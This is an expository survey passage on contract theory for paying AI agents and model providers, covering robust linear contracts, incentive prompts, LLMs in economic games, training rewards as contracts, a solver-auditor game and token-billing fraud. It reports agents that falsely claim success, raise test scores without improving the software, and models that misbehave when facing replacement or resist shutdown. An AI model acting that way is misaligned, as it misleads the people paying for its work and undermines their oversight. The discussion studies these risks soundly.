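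The proof turns any contract into a linear one with at least as good a guarantee. The contract in the top row gives three points, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (7, 3), on a graph with the value of the result on the horizontal axis and the payment on the vertical axis. The expected value and expected payment of any possible action give a point in the triangle with those three corners. The agent takes only actions with an expected payment of at least 0.5. The worst of those for the principal lies on the triangle's upper edge, the line from (0, 0) to (7, 3).

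The principal can now use that line as the contract, which gives the agent a share of 3/7. This never pays less than the old contract, so the known actions earn the agent at least as much as before. Every action now lies on the line, where the principal earns more whenever the agent does. The principal therefore does at least as well as at the old worst point. In this case the guarantee rises from 0.67 to 0.95, because the provider now also earns something for a result worth 1. With some contracts the line starts above zero, but the principal can drop the fixed part without affecting the agent's choice.

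Carroll shows that the result holds under several changes to the model. A linear contract still has the best guarantee if the agent insists on some minimum expected profit, and a menu of contracts doesn't improve on it. If the principal also observes other measures, such as running time, and knows the least it could cost to reach any given averages of them, the best contract is a weighted sum of the measures, possibly plus a constant.

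### Knowing only the averages

A customer who has read benchmark results may know how well each model does on average, but not how much its results vary. Dütting and colleagues (2018) analyse this case. The principal knows every action, its cost and its expected value, and judges a contract by the least favourable outcome probabilities that fit those expected values. A linear contract is again best, provided the worst possible result is worth nothing.

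When only the average outcome of each action is known, the best linear contract has the highest guaranteed payoff. Suppose every action leads either to the worthless result or to the most valuable one, with probabilities that match the known averages. Only two payments matter in this case, so no contract can beat the best linear one. A linear contract's payoff depends only on the averages, so it is the same under any other probabilities that match them.

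In the three-action example, the principal can be sure of 3 this way. The contract that pays 3 for the top result may leave it only 2.29, as in the earlier example of a misjudged small model. A guarantee of 3 is far better than 1.07, but it requires the principal to know everything the provider could do and what each option costs.

### What a guarantee is worth

The best guarantee may still be small. If the only known action is worth 100 and costs 97.2, the best guarantee is 0.02, although the action creates welfare of 2.8. For the bug fix worth $200 that takes $2 of computing, the best share is 10% and the guarantee is $162. Even here, if the provider has no other actions, the protection costs the principal $18, because it keeps $180 with a 10% share and would have kept $198 with a 1% share.

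The criterion is also extremely cautious. In the three-action example, moving from a 50% share to the "best" 57.7% raises the guarantee by 0.07 but lowers the payoff by 0.46 if the agent has no unknown actions. Few buyers would make that trade. The worst case is always an action that costs the agent nothing, which Carroll concedes is unrealistic, but a linear contract remains optimal when each level of expected output has a minimum cost. The theorem needs only one unknown action, though that action must be able to take almost any form. If the principal could be sure that all unknown actions resembled the known ones, a nonlinear contract might have a better guarantee.

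Another objection is that the theorem compares only contracts with fixed terms. *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues, 2025) recounts a 2023 result by Kambhampati that a principal can usually raise its guarantee by choosing at random between two linear contracts. This helps even though the agent sees its contract before it acts, because the unknown actions are the same under either contract, and a shortcut that does the most damage at one share does less at another. The paper then finds the best way to randomise, which still uses only linear contracts. In its example, the guarantee rises from 1.25 to 1.53. The proportional gain grows without limit as the cost of the known action approaches its value.

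For the three-action example, the formula gives a random share between 0 and about 70%, which raises the guarantee from 1.07 to 1.83. But the principal also gets exactly 1.83 if there are no unknown actions, compared with 2.54 from the fixed share. The gain disappears if the set of actions can depend on the share drawn, as it can when a provider learns its share and then spends a month looking for shortcuts.

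### Learning the share by trial

A principal that buys thousands of similar tasks can experiment instead of guarding against the worst case. In each of *S* rounds, it offers a contract, sees the result and adjusts. Its regret is the total payoff it loses compared with using the best fixed contract of the same kind from the start. *The Sample Complexity of Online Contract Design* (Zhu, Bates and colleagues, 2022) works out how fast regret must grow with *S* when values, costs and payments are all scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

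For linear contracts, regret over *S* rounds grows as *S*^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors. For general contracts with *m* outcomes, no method can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than *S*^(1 − 1/(*m* + 2)), which is nearly proportional to *S* when *m* is large. Ignoring constants, reaching an average regret of 0.1 per round takes about a thousand rounds with linear contracts and can take a trillion with general contracts and ten outcomes.

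Linear contracts are easier to learn because setting the share slightly too high costs little, as in the bad case. Raising the share by ε costs the principal at most ε per round, since the agent's action is at least as valuable as before. The principal therefore needs to test only a limited number of evenly spaced shares. If it tests *K* shares, one lies at most 1/*K* above the best share, which costs at most *S*/*K* over all *S* rounds. Finding the best of the *K* shares costs about √(*KS*). The two costs balance at about *S*^(2/3) each when *K* is about *S*^(1/3). For a million rounds, that means testing about a hundred shares.

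A general contract has no such safe direction in which to adjust payments. In the six-outcome example, raising the payment for the best result would push the agent towards action 4, which the principal doesn't want. The principal must also search over all *m* payments at once. With ten payments and a hundred possible levels for each, there are 10²⁰ possible contracts.

The trillion rounds are a worst case that arises only with an enormous number of actions. *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* (2026) cites a method for general contracts whose regret grows as *mⁿS*^(4/5), where *m* is the number of outcomes, *n* the number of actions and *S* the number of rounds. This is a better rate, but with ten outcomes and four actions the factor *mⁿ* is 10,000. The bound on average loss then falls below 1, the most the principal could lose under any method,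 only after about 10²⁰ rounds. The method may do better in practice than its bound.

However, a learner using linear contracts only approaches the best linear contract, which may be far from optimal. The analysis also assumes that the agent does what pays best in each round. A provider that expects to serve the same customer for years could do poor work when offered a low share so that the customer learns to offer more.

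The comparison changes if the principal can study agents before offering them a contract. In *The Pseudo-Dimension of Contracts*, Dütting, Feldman and colleagues (2025) assume the principal samples agents and learns each one's costs and probabilities in full. They ask how many agents the principal must sample to find, with probability 1 − δ, a contract within ε of the best one of a given kind.

| Kind of contract | Sample needed, apart from logarithmic factors |
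|---|---|
| Linear | log(1/δ)/ε² |
| Any payments between 0 and 1 | (*m* + log(1/δ))/ε² |
| Any payments, with no upper limit | no finite sample is enough |

General contracts with capped payments now need only moderately more data than linear ones. The repeated version takes so long because it requires learning what each hidden action leads to, which the sample here reveals directly. A customer can't collect such a sample from closed providers, but it could come closer with models it can download and run, because it can measure both their costs and their results. The impossibility in the bottom row is a good reason to cap payments, which a fixed share does automatically.

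*The Optimal Sample Complexity of Linear Contracts* (Høgsgaard, 2026) removes the remaining logarithmic factor for linear contracts, so the number of samples depends only on ε and δ. The principal also no longer needs each agent's full profile, as long as it can work out the sample's average payoff under any share. The constants, which Høgsgaard did not try to keep small, are too large for the theorem to be practical. Its formula gives about three million samples to come within 0.1 of the best share's payoff with 95% confidence, while a standard calculation for twenty evenly spaced shares gives about 5,300.

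### Agents that are wrong about their own work

All these results assume that the agent knows what its actions lead to. But an AI agent may believe that a quick patch will work when it won't. *Contracting with an Agent Under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an agent with mistaken beliefs in small random tasks with five states, three actions and three steps. The principal knows the true probabilities and the agent's costs.

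When the principal also knew the agent's beliefs, it could promise large payments for events that the agent wrongly thought likely. It promised more than it would have to a well-informed agent, but paid out less. The agent earned less than it expected, and the principal did better than it would have with an agent that shared its knowledge.

The principal did worse when it had to infer the beliefs from the agent's behaviour. It started with 300 candidate sets of beliefs and updated their probabilities over 200 episodes. It settled on the right candidate when episodes had three steps, but sometimes didn't when they had only one, because the agent rarely or never reached some of the states that would have told the candidates apart. Small errors in the estimated probabilities could cause large losses. The simulations used very small problems, and the principal could see the agent's actions, so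 they don't cover moral hazard.

Yılmaz and colleagues don't test linear contracts, but mistaken beliefs weaken the guarantee, which relies on the agent actually earning at least what the known actions would bring. Suppose the provider in the three-action example believes that a free shortcut produces results worth 6 on average, when it really produces nothing. The provider will take the shortcut under a 57.7% share, and the principal will get 0 instead of the guaranteed 1.07. Both sides share the loss, so the provider has a reason to find its mistake, but the contract doesn't protect the principal until it does.

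### How well "unknown actions" describes a capable AI agent

In one respect, the description fits AI agents better than the salespeople and managers the theory was developed to describe. In their 2024 survey, Dütting and colleagues expect AI agents to have huge sets of possible actions, and suggest that programmed agents may be "hyper-rational" in choosing among them. A capable agent may find an approach that neither its user nor its provider had thought of, which makes a contract tuned to a known list of actions risky. The theorem also assumes that the agent reliably finds the best-paid action, as a hyper-rational agent would.

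The theorem also requires the known actions to stay available, but a provider can retire a model or run short of capacity. If the large model disappears in the three-action example, the guarantee at a 57.7% share falls from 1.07 to 0.96. If both models disappear, it falls to zero. A customer could require in the agreement that a named model stay available, though it would have trouble checking that the provider runs it.

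Payment must also depend on the actual value of the result. If it depends on a test score instead, the agent could gain without the principal gaining, by taking an action the principal doesn't know about that raises the score without improving the software.

Carroll notes that the model doesn't suit situations in which the agent could gain a great deal from undesirable actions, such as stealing the output. This is the most serious mismatch with AI agents, which often have access to private code or customer records that their provider might exploit. If the private benefit is limited, the model can allow for it by adding its largest possible value to the cost of the known action. For the $200 bug fix, a private benefit of up to $50 raises the best share from 10% to 51% and cuts the guarantee from $162 to $48. If the benefit could exceed $198, the entire welfare from the fix, no contract guarantees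 the principal anything.

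## Do AI agents respond to contracts at all?

The theorems above assume an agent that takes whichever action maximises its payment minus its cost. Whether this is realistic depends on who or what receives the payment. The recipient could be the company that runs a model, a deployed model whose instructions describe a payment, or a model in training whose behaviour is adjusted by a reward.

The assumption that an agent responds to contracts is safest when the agent is a company. A provider pays for its computing, keeps the rest of its fees, and can change its settings whenever that is profitable. It also doesn't need to know contract theory to find its best action. In the simulations of *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, trial-and-error algorithms played both customer and provider under a linear contract and settled close to the predicted equilibrium. A real provider also has a reputation to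 protect, so it may work harder than the contract alone would make it.

### Promises in a prompt

A user can only promise to pay a running model, and the evidence suggests that such promises have very little effect. In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked five models 198 PhD-level science questions and 100 engineering questions, 25 times each. They compared a plain prompt with eight others, including promises of a thousand-dollar tip and a trillion-dollar tip and a threat to kick a puppy. Five of the 40 comparisons on the science questions showed a statistically significant difference, all in two small Gemini models. The largest gain on either test was about ten percentage points, for one model on the engineering questions, when the prompt described a mother who needed money for cancer treatment. An email threatening to shut the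 model down made both Gemini models perform worse, because they responded to the email instead of the question.

Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, repeated the comparison with newer models and added a second one that varied real resources. The experiment used 60 office tasks with answers that a program could check, 15 each in calendar scheduling, table filtering, document search and planning. Each task ran under four conditions, which combined two prompts with two sets of resources, for 240 runs. The prompt was either neutral or told the model that its bonus and continued employment depended on success. The resources were either a small model with one attempt, or a richer package that sent the more valuable tasks to a larger model with a bigger thinking budget and gave every failed task a second attempt with feedback.

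The incentive wording had no detectable effect. The small model solved 54 of the 60 tasks under the neutral prompt and 52 under the incentive prompt, a difference chance would easily produce (*p* = 0.62). With the richer package, the models solved all 60 under either prompt. The improvement came almost entirely from scheduling, the hardest group, where success under the neutral prompt rose from 0.60 to 1.00. Su's abstract gives *p* = 0.008 for this rise, but the results section gives that figure for all 60 tasks under the incentive wording. The corresponding figure for the neutral prompt is 0.032. The cost rose 4.8 times, assuming that a token from the larger model costs four times as much, and the value per unit of cost fell from 6.64 to 1.62.

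Neither result is much evidence about contracts. The small model already solved nearly everything except the scheduling problems, so the wording could have helped on only about 15 tasks. The richer package was not an incentive by Su's own definition, which requires that the principal can set it and the agent can see it in advance, that it depends on verified results, and that it changes what the agent can do or what it gets. The larger model went to the more valuable tasks regardless of past performance, and the second attempt went to tasks the model had failed, so an agent seeking more resources would have had a reason to fail. The runs do show that a larger model with a second chance solves more scheduling problems.

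The same paper reports much stronger results from a simulation, in which a full scheme of bonuses, reviews and promotions raised the value obtained per unit of resources from 7.09 to 16.67. The simulation used no language model, and its agent chose its effort by maximising a formula that included the bonus, so Su built the response to incentives into the simulation. Even so, raising the bonus rate by half had no clear effect on the result, while removing the rule that matched models to tasks cut it by 79%. When nobody checked the simulated agent's work, a third of its claims of success were false, with or without a bonus, because Su had preset how often it would overclaim. In the real runs, at most 1.7% of the answers were false claims of success, though the tasks were short and the models had little control over how their work was reported.

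### Games with stated payoffs

Models respond strongly to payoffs in experiments that let them choose between actions with a stated payoff for each. These experiments are closer to contract theory than promising a tip for answering exam questions, because a tip doesn't change which answer is correct.

Yao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?*, had models act for a seller and a buyer. The seller could spend $8,000 adapting a product to the buyer's needs. The adaptation raised the product's value to the buyer from $10,000 to $22,000 but was useless to anyone else. Without a contract, the buyer can wait until the seller has spent the money and then offer almost nothing, so a seller who foresees this won't adapt the product. If the buyer instead has an option to purchase at $15,000 and no other sale is allowed, the buyer will use the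 option only if the product is worth more than $15,000, so the seller adapts it and makes $7,000. The seller loses this protection if the buyer may decline the option and make a lower offer.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed this reasoning almost without exception. As sellers, they adapted in all 288 games with the strict option and in none of the 864 games with no contract, a non-binding reference price or a renegotiable option. Human sellers behaved differently in a laboratory experiment with the same structure (Hoppe and Schmitz, 2011). They invested in 41.5% of pairs without a contract and in 67.2% with the renegotiable option, although in theory that option is worthless to them. A contract that relies on the other side's sense of fairness may therefore work between people but not between models.

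Yao and colleagues tested whether the models were just repeating a textbook lesson that options protect investments. They changed the numbers so that adapting would lose money even under the strict option, and 184 of 185 sellers declined to adapt. When the seller could name the price, every seller adapted without a contract, which the theory also predicts. Removing the instruction to maximise profit did not change the sellers' investment decisions, but every model still had the role of a firm's sales or purchasing agent, whose obvious aim is profit.

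That game has no hidden action, because the buyer sees whether the seller has adapted. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested a linear contract in a setting closer to hidden effort. A model could answer an easy question for a sure 0.35, or instead incur a cost *k* to find out which of another agent's options was unsafe. Finding out made the team succeed, which was worth 1, and the model received a share α of that. The effort is therefore worthwhile only if α is above 0.35 + *k*, so with a cost of 0.10 the model needs a share of more than 45%.

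Malenfant varied the cost and the share over 3,015 decisions per model. Three of the five models switched close to the predicted share, with average errors of 0.013 to 0.030. The table shows how often they made the effort when it would leave them 0.05 worse off, equally well off, or 0.05 better off.

| Model | 0.05 worse off | Indifferent | 0.05 better off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 69% | 100% |
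| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 3% | nearly 100% |

Theorists assume that an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers, and they treat this assumption as harmless. In the middle column, Opus did so every time and Nemotron almost never. A principal who pays exactly the minimum share could get full effort from one model and none from another, so it is worth paying the tiny bonus above that share that theorists ignore.

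The other two models, Muse Spark 1.1 and Fable 5, made the effort more than half the time at every share tested. Fable did so in 97.9% of the decisions where making the effort left it worse off. It correctly answered every question about which action paid more, so it wasn't confused. Its written reasons sometimes acknowledged the loss and put the other agent's safety first. Opus made the effort in 46.3% of such decisions overall, but in 15% of those where the loss was only 0.05, so it must have made the effort more often when the loss was larger, which no agent in the standard model does.

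A principal benefits when an agent works without being paid enough to justify the effort, but can't rely on it. In a fuller version of the game, both agents were models and each depended on the other's effort. Effort then pays only if the other agent also makes it and its cost, *k*, is below 0.15. Fable had looked generous earlier, but it gave up early here, making the effort only 6% of the time when *k* was exactly 0.15. Sol had followed its own payoff almost perfectly, yet it made the effort 99% of the time at 0.15 and still 70% of the time at 0.30, well past the point where it paid. A principal would have to test a model on the actual job to know how it responds to a share.

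Models have also played the principal. Yao and colleagues cite a moral-hazard experiment by Kirshner and colleagues (2025) in which models mostly chose enforceable incentive contracts, whereas people in that role often promised a discretionary bonus and relied on trust.

In all of these games the payoffs are numbers in a prompt, and no model bears a cost or keeps a payment. The results show that a model can work out what a contract rewards and will usually act on it when its role is to earn money for someone. If a provider lets a model negotiate sales or choose settings on its behalf, the model may therefore exploit a badly designed contract more consistently than the provider's staff would. The results don't show that a model fixing a bug privately wants to save effort and would work harder for a larger share.

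### Reward as a contract

In training, a reward rule resembles a contract because the developer fixes in advance what each observable outcome earns. Training also has a form of hidden action, since a grader that sees only the final answer can't distinguish careful reasoning from a lucky guess. But training lacks the features of a contract noted earlier, such as the agent's ability to decline the job. The likeness also fails because a reward changes the agent itself and not just what it chooses, as a contract does.

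Unlike an employee, who reads the terms and works out what pays, a model in training may never see the terms, but the scores its answers receive still change it. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore says that training "incentivizes" a behaviour only when it makes that behaviour locally more probable, without assuming that the model thinks about rewards.

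Training undermines the usual reasoning about best responses. If a contract offers a large sum for a result nobody has yet produced, a capable agent may set out to produce it. But in training, a reward has no direct effect, however large, if the model never generates the answer that earns it. The optimal contract's inequalities compare the chosen action with every alternative, including those the model never generates, so a developer can't use them to predict what behaviour training will produce.

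Learned behaviour also outlasts the rule that produced it. Malenfant used an optimiser that rewrites a model's instructions to raise its score. During optimisation, the option with the highest visible value was always the unsafe one. With the rewritten instructions, Muse avoided that option and took the next best. Team success rose from 22% to 100%, while the share of cases in which Muse paid to find out the truth fell from 51% to almost zero. Malenfant then froze the instructions and changed the episodes so that value no longer predicted danger. Success fell to 12.5%, and to zero when the original link was reversed. Without the rewritten instructions, Muse reached 89% and 100% in the same two tests. An agent choosing afresh would have gone back to paying for the information once the link was gone. The optimiser changed the instructions rather than the model's weights, but training on weights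 can also entrench a habit in this way.

### The solver and the auditor

Agarwal and colleagues take the comparison with contracts further than most by borrowing from the economics of crime, in which an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance and severity of punishment. In their game, a model called the solver gives an answer, and a second model, the auditor, decides whether to have it checked. The solver gets an extra reward Ω from a bad answer that looks good. If an audit exposes the bad answer, the solver receives *r*_M instead of the normal reward *r*_A. The auditor earns *r*_catch for exposing a bad answer, loses *r*_fp for challenging a good one, and loses *r*_audit for every check.

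In equilibrium, each side must be indifferent between its two actions. If the solver strictly preferred to be honest, the auditor would stop checking, and the solver would then stop being honest. The solver is indifferent when the expected loss from an audit equals the gain from a bad answer, which gives the audit rate

Ω / (*r*_A − *r*_M).

A larger penalty widens the gap in the denominator, so it lowers the audit rate. The auditor's indifference gives the proportion of good answers,

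(*r*_catch − *r*_audit) / (*r*_catch + *r*_fp),

and the solver's penalty doesn't appear in it at all. Suppose Ω is 1, the gap is 4, catching a bad answer earns 3, and a check and a false alarm cost 1 each. Half the answers are then good and the auditor checks a quarter of them. Doubling the gap to 8 halves the audit rate to one in eight, and still only half the answers are good. The principal saves on audits, but the share of all answers that are bad and unchecked rises from 37.5% to 43.75%. Raising the auditor's reward for a catch from 3 to 9 would do far more, because the proportion of good answers would rise to 80%.

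This finding comes from the equations, and the main experiments don't test penalties of different sizes. Agarwal and colleagues also point out that models may not settle at this equilibrium during training, because it is generally unstable. They conclude that the rewards should change as training proceeds.

To try this, they trained two copies of a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The solver either wrote a program or abstained, and the auditor either wrote one test meant to expose a bug or abstained. Training ran for 80 rounds. In each round, an algorithm chose one of eight reward tables, the solver and then the auditor trained on it, and they measured the outcome on separate problems. The algorithm favoured tables whose recent outcomes scored well on a fixed scale of what the principal wants, but it kept trying tables with less data. The scale gives 1 for a correct program that the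 auditor leaves alone, 0.5 for a bug it catches, 0.1 for abstaining, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for a bug it misses. They describe abstaining as preferable to a wrong attempt, yet this scale gives a caught bug five times the score of abstaining.

The table shows the percentage of the solver's outputs on the separate problems that were wrong programs. The model started at 61.9%.

| Training method | Wrong programs at the end |
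|---|---|
| Reward table chosen anew each round | 28.6% |
| Fixed default table | 59.8% |
| Fixed reward for correctness only | 60.8% |
| Solver trained alone | 62.2% |

Abstaining more often would by itself lower this rate, but the solver's attempts also succeeded more often. The advantage carried over only partly to 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, another benchmark. The adaptively trained solver gave wrong programs for 57% of them, against 84% under the fixed correctness reward, the simplest rule. But it abstained so often that it solved fewer problems, and by the principal's own measure it scored below both the fixed correctness reward and the untrained model. Each method was trained only once, so neither ranking is secure. Still, the simplest rule's lead over the adaptive one on new problems should worry anyone who tunes a complicated scheme on one set of tasks.

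### Whose interests does a contract address?

A more basic objection is that moral hazard requires someone who gains by slacking, and a language model doesn't pay for its electricity and has nothing to spend a bonus on. If it does poor work, the cause is a lack of ability or a flaw in its training, and paying it a larger share of the result won't fix either. Su, who builds an employment system for agents, concedes that "we cannot pay a language model" and explicitly makes no claim that agents have needs or feelings.

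One reply is that the provider has interests even if the model has none. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (2025) gives the example of an AI agent that pads its answers to charge clients more. The extra money goes to whoever runs the agent, so this is ordinary moral hazard on the part of a company. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) adds that developers, platforms and advertisers, which it calls "shadow principals", can all shape an agent that appears to serve its user. This reply seems right to the extent that the contract pays the company and the company can change how the model behaves.

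Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, go further and apply the framework to the models themselves. A supervising model can't see everything its sub-agents have read, or how they reached their answers. They argue that models can also acquire goals of their own, citing simulated tests in which leading models misbehaved when they faced replacement or a conflict between goals. The case for treating this as a contract problem depends on those goals, because an honest sub-agent can simply report any information its supervisor lacks.

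If such goals exist, they are not a desire for money. Rauba and colleagues illustrate their argument with a gold miner who works harder for a bonus, but a model that acts to avoid replacement would need a different kind of reward, perhaps a promise of continued operation. Su's proposed system offers something similar by making an agent's future resources depend on its record. Su also warns that a capable agent could learn to protect its own continuation, which a safe system should avoid. An incentive scheme that gives the agent something to lose is a poor remedy for an agent that resists being switched off.

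Paying the provider avoids that danger, but the provider may also earn money from others. Suppose an advertiser pays the provider $50 whenever its coding agent builds a certain paid service into a customer's software. For the $200 bug fix, a private benefit of that size raised the best share under Carroll's criterion from 10% to 51%, but a customer who doesn't know about the advertiser would still offer 10%.

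## How well do simple contracts work for buying work from language models?

A fixed price per token is a simple contract, but it ties payment to the length of the answer rather than its value.

### What payment per token rewards

Suppose a provider charges $10 per million tokens. Its large model costs $4 per million tokens to run and its small model costs $1. A customer pays for the large model and should get an answer of 1,000 tokens. The table shows, in cents, what the provider earns if it is honest and if it cheats in each of three ways. The last column assumes a price per character that brings in the same revenue on the honest answer.

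| | Revenue | Cost | Profit | Profit if paid per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, 1,000 tokens | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Large model, answer twice as long | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Small model, 1,000 tokens | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Large model, 1,000 tokens billed as 1,100 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The trick in the bottom row works because the same text can be split into tokens in different ways. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model writes "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", but the provider bills for four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus". The customer sees the same word either way. A provider that cheats like this could win customers by advertising half its rivals' price per token, then report twice as many tokens and charge the same total.

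Artola Velasco and colleagues propose charging per character, which the customer can count. They prove that among prices that add up token by token, only prices based on characters remove the provider's incentive to misreport which tokens the model produced. If the token "Dam" had a different price from the separate tokens "D", "a" and "m" combined, a provider whose model had produced the cheaper version would report the more expensive one. The price of every token must therefore equal the total price of its characters.

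A provider can switch from charging per token to charging per character without changing its average profit by multiplying its price per token by the average number of tokens per character. Some answers then become more profitable and others less. In a test with Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, and an average margin of 20%, about 92% of answers still made money. The rest had few characters per token, as answers in languages other than English often do, so a provider might prefer to avoid customers who need such answers. But charging per character would also reward the provider for fitting more text into each token, which charging per token discourages.

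As the table shows, payment per character doesn't remove the other two temptations, because the price still doesn't depend on how good the answer is. Artola Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could still make its answers wordier, and they treat the secret use of cheaper models as a separate problem.

### Paying a share of the accuracy

In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson tie the payment to accuracy, the percentage of questions answered correctly. The provider secretly chooses a model and the number of tokens, *x*, to spend on each question. Accuracy rises quickly with the first tokens and then levels off:

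*q*(*x*) = *M*(1 − e^(−*kx*))

Here *M* is the highest accuracy the model can reach and *k* is the rate at which it gets there. Each token costs the provider *c* times what one percentage point of accuracy is worth to the principal.

An extra token adds *Mk*e^(−*kx*) to accuracy, and the provider receives the share α of that. It keeps adding tokens until its gain from one more falls to *c*. The first token adds the most, *Mk*, so the provider does no work unless α is above the activation threshold,

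τ = *c*/(*Mk*).

This is the cost of the first token as a fraction of the value it adds. Above the threshold, the provider spends ln(α/τ)/*k* tokens and reaches an accuracy of *M*(1 − τ/α). The principal keeps the fraction 1 − α of this, so its payoff is

*M*(1 + τ − α − τ/α).

Raising the share α gives away more of the result but buys more tokens. The payoff is highest at α = √τ, where it equals *M*(1 − √τ)².

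Suppose τ is 0.04, so that the first token costs 4% of what it adds. The best share is then 0.2. The provider stops at 80% of the model's highest accuracy, and the principal keeps 0.64*M*. Welfare would be highest at 96% of the model's highest accuracy, at about 0.83*M*, so the principal keeps about 77% of the greatest possible welfare. The provider keeps about 11.5%, and the remaining 11.5% is lost because the provider stops too early. At the best share, the provider always uses exactly half the tokens that would maximise welfare.

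Carroll's best guarantee for a single known action has the same formula if the action is worth *M* and costs τ*M*. The cautious share is the right one here because a provider that can save a few tokens at a time will respond to any cut in its share. It looked wasteful when the provider could only choose between a few fixed actions.

Sreenivas and Larson do not compare their linear contract with the optimal non-linear one, but the comparison is easy for a single model. In their theory, accuracy does not depend on luck, so the principal can work out from it exactly how many tokens the provider spent. The principal could pay 0.129*M* for reaching 96% of the highest accuracy and nothing for less. This just covers the provider's cost, so the principal would keep all the welfare. The approximation ratio is therefore 1.30.

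That threshold contract is fragile, however. If tokens cost the provider 25% more than the principal believes, the payment no longer covers the provider's cost, so the provider does nothing and the principal gets nothing. With the 20% share, the principal would still get 0.60*M*, within half a percent of what the best linear contract for the higher cost would give. Even a provider that did everything the threshold required would often miss it by chance, because Sreenivas and Larson's experiments measure accuracy on batches of 16 questions, where a single answer changes the result by more than six percentage points.

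### When the provider switches to the better model

The provider can also choose between a small model and a large one that costs more per token but can reach a higher accuracy. At share α, a model with threshold τ earns the provider

*M*(α − τ − τ ln(α/τ)).

If the small model has the lower threshold, the provider uses it first and switches to the large model at some share θ, because the large model's higher accuracy becomes worth more to the provider as the share rises. θ is below 1 only if the large model creates more welfare than the small one. A principal that wants the large model must then offer at least θ, even if √τ is lower. If the large model has the lower threshold, the provider never uses the small one.

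Reasoning models use many tokens before they produce any answer. Sreenivas and Larson treat these start-up tokens as a fixed cost, which raises the share a provider needs to break even. For a small DeepSeek reasoning model on mathematics questions, that share is about 8% without the start-up tokens and nearly triples with them.

To test the theory, they fitted the accuracy curve to six small open models from the Llama, DeepSeek and Gemma families, using questions from mathematics competitions (MATH) and from many subjects (MMLU-Pro). A learning algorithm then took the provider's role for 2,000 rounds. It was given a random share in each round and learned by trial which model and token budget paid best. The table compares the predicted switching shares with those the algorithm learned.

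| Pair of models | MATH, predicted | MATH, learned | MMLU-Pro, predicted | MMLU-Pro, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B and 3B | 0.367 | 0.409 | 0.589 | 0.633 |
| DeepSeek R1, 1.5B and 7B | 0.731 | 0.817 | 0.309 | 0.286 |
| Gemma 4, E2B and E4B | 0.255 | 0.286 | 0.339 | 0.286 |
| Llama 1B and Gemma E4B | 0.419 | 0.388 | 0.520 | 0.592 |

The predictions are off by up to about 16%. In the four pairings where the theory predicted no switch, the algorithm didn't switch. But Sreenivas and Larson set the token costs themselves, and for most pairings they chose the larger model's cost so that a switch would occur. The results support the theory of how a provider responds, but they can't show what share a real provider would need.

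Even errors of this size can be expensive for the principal. Under the fitted curves for the two Llama models on MATH, the principal does best by paying 36.7%, the share at which the provider switches to the larger model. Its payoff is then 44.6, about 72% of the greatest welfare. But if the provider actually switches at 40.9%, as the algorithm did, it will still run the small model at 36.7%, and the principal's payoff will be only 30.0. A share of 41% would have left the principal with 42.3, so, as with the linear contracts discussed earlier, slightly overpaying is safer than slightly underpaying.

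Sreenivas and Larson also let three larger language models make the provider's choices, telling them to maximise profit and showing them their last 20 decisions. All three chose the better model more often as the share rose, though the increase was less sharp than with the learning algorithm, and used fewer tokens than would have maximised profit. A customer might therefore get less effort than the theory predicts from a provider that leaves these settings to a language model.

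### Paying for a score

The linear contract above requires the principal to know the provider's cost per token. Saig and colleagues instead assume the principal knows the upper bound mentioned earlier, *b*, on how much more the best model costs to run than the cheapest. The principal also knows how often each model earns each score, and wants the provider to use the best model whatever the exact costs are.

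Their solution treats the contract as a statistical test that uses the score to determine whether to attribute the answer to the best model. The provider receives a sum *B* if the answer passes and nothing otherwise. Let TP be the chance that the best model's answer passes and FP the highest chance that any cheaper model's answer does. Running the best model instead of a cheaper one then raises the provider's expected payment by at least *B*(TP − FP). Setting *B* = *b*/(TP − FP) makes this gain cover any cost difference up to *b*.

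The best test depends on what the principal wants to keep low. In the earlier two-model example, the large model cost 2 more than the small one and was better at writing correct patches and at fixing a second bug. The principal could pay for a correct patch or for fixing the second bug.

| Payment for | TP | FP | Payment if earned | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any correct patch | 80% | 50% | 6.67 | 5.33 |
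| Only a patch that also fixes the second bug | 20% | 5% | 13.33 | 2.67 |

The first test has the larger gap between TP and FP, so it gives a lower maximum payment. The second has the lower ratio of FP to TP, so it gives a lower expected payment. Saig and colleagues prove a general version of this for contracts that work for every cost difference up to *b*. Among these contracts, the test with the largest gap, and so the lowest sum of error rates, gives the lowest maximum payment. The test with the lowest ratio of FP to TP gives the lowest expected payment.

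If higher scores are always stronger evidence of a more expensive model, the contract with the lowest maximum payment is a threshold contract. Otherwise, this contract may pay less for some higher scores than for some lower ones, or pay only part of *B* for some scores.

The contract is more expensive when the principal doesn't know the provider's costs, because the principal must treat every cheaper model as if it saved the provider the full amount *b*. If the smallest actual saving is *a*, the maximum payment can be up to *b*/*a* times what it would be with known costs.

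Saig and colleagues calculated the actual increase in payment for three sizes of Llama 2 and CodeLlama models, using estimates of the models' electricity use. On two sets of programming problems, where each answer either passes or fails, not knowing the costs raised the payment by about 15%. If failed code is worth nothing, a threshold contract is the same as a linear one here, so the increase comes from uncertainty about costs, not from the contract's simplicity.

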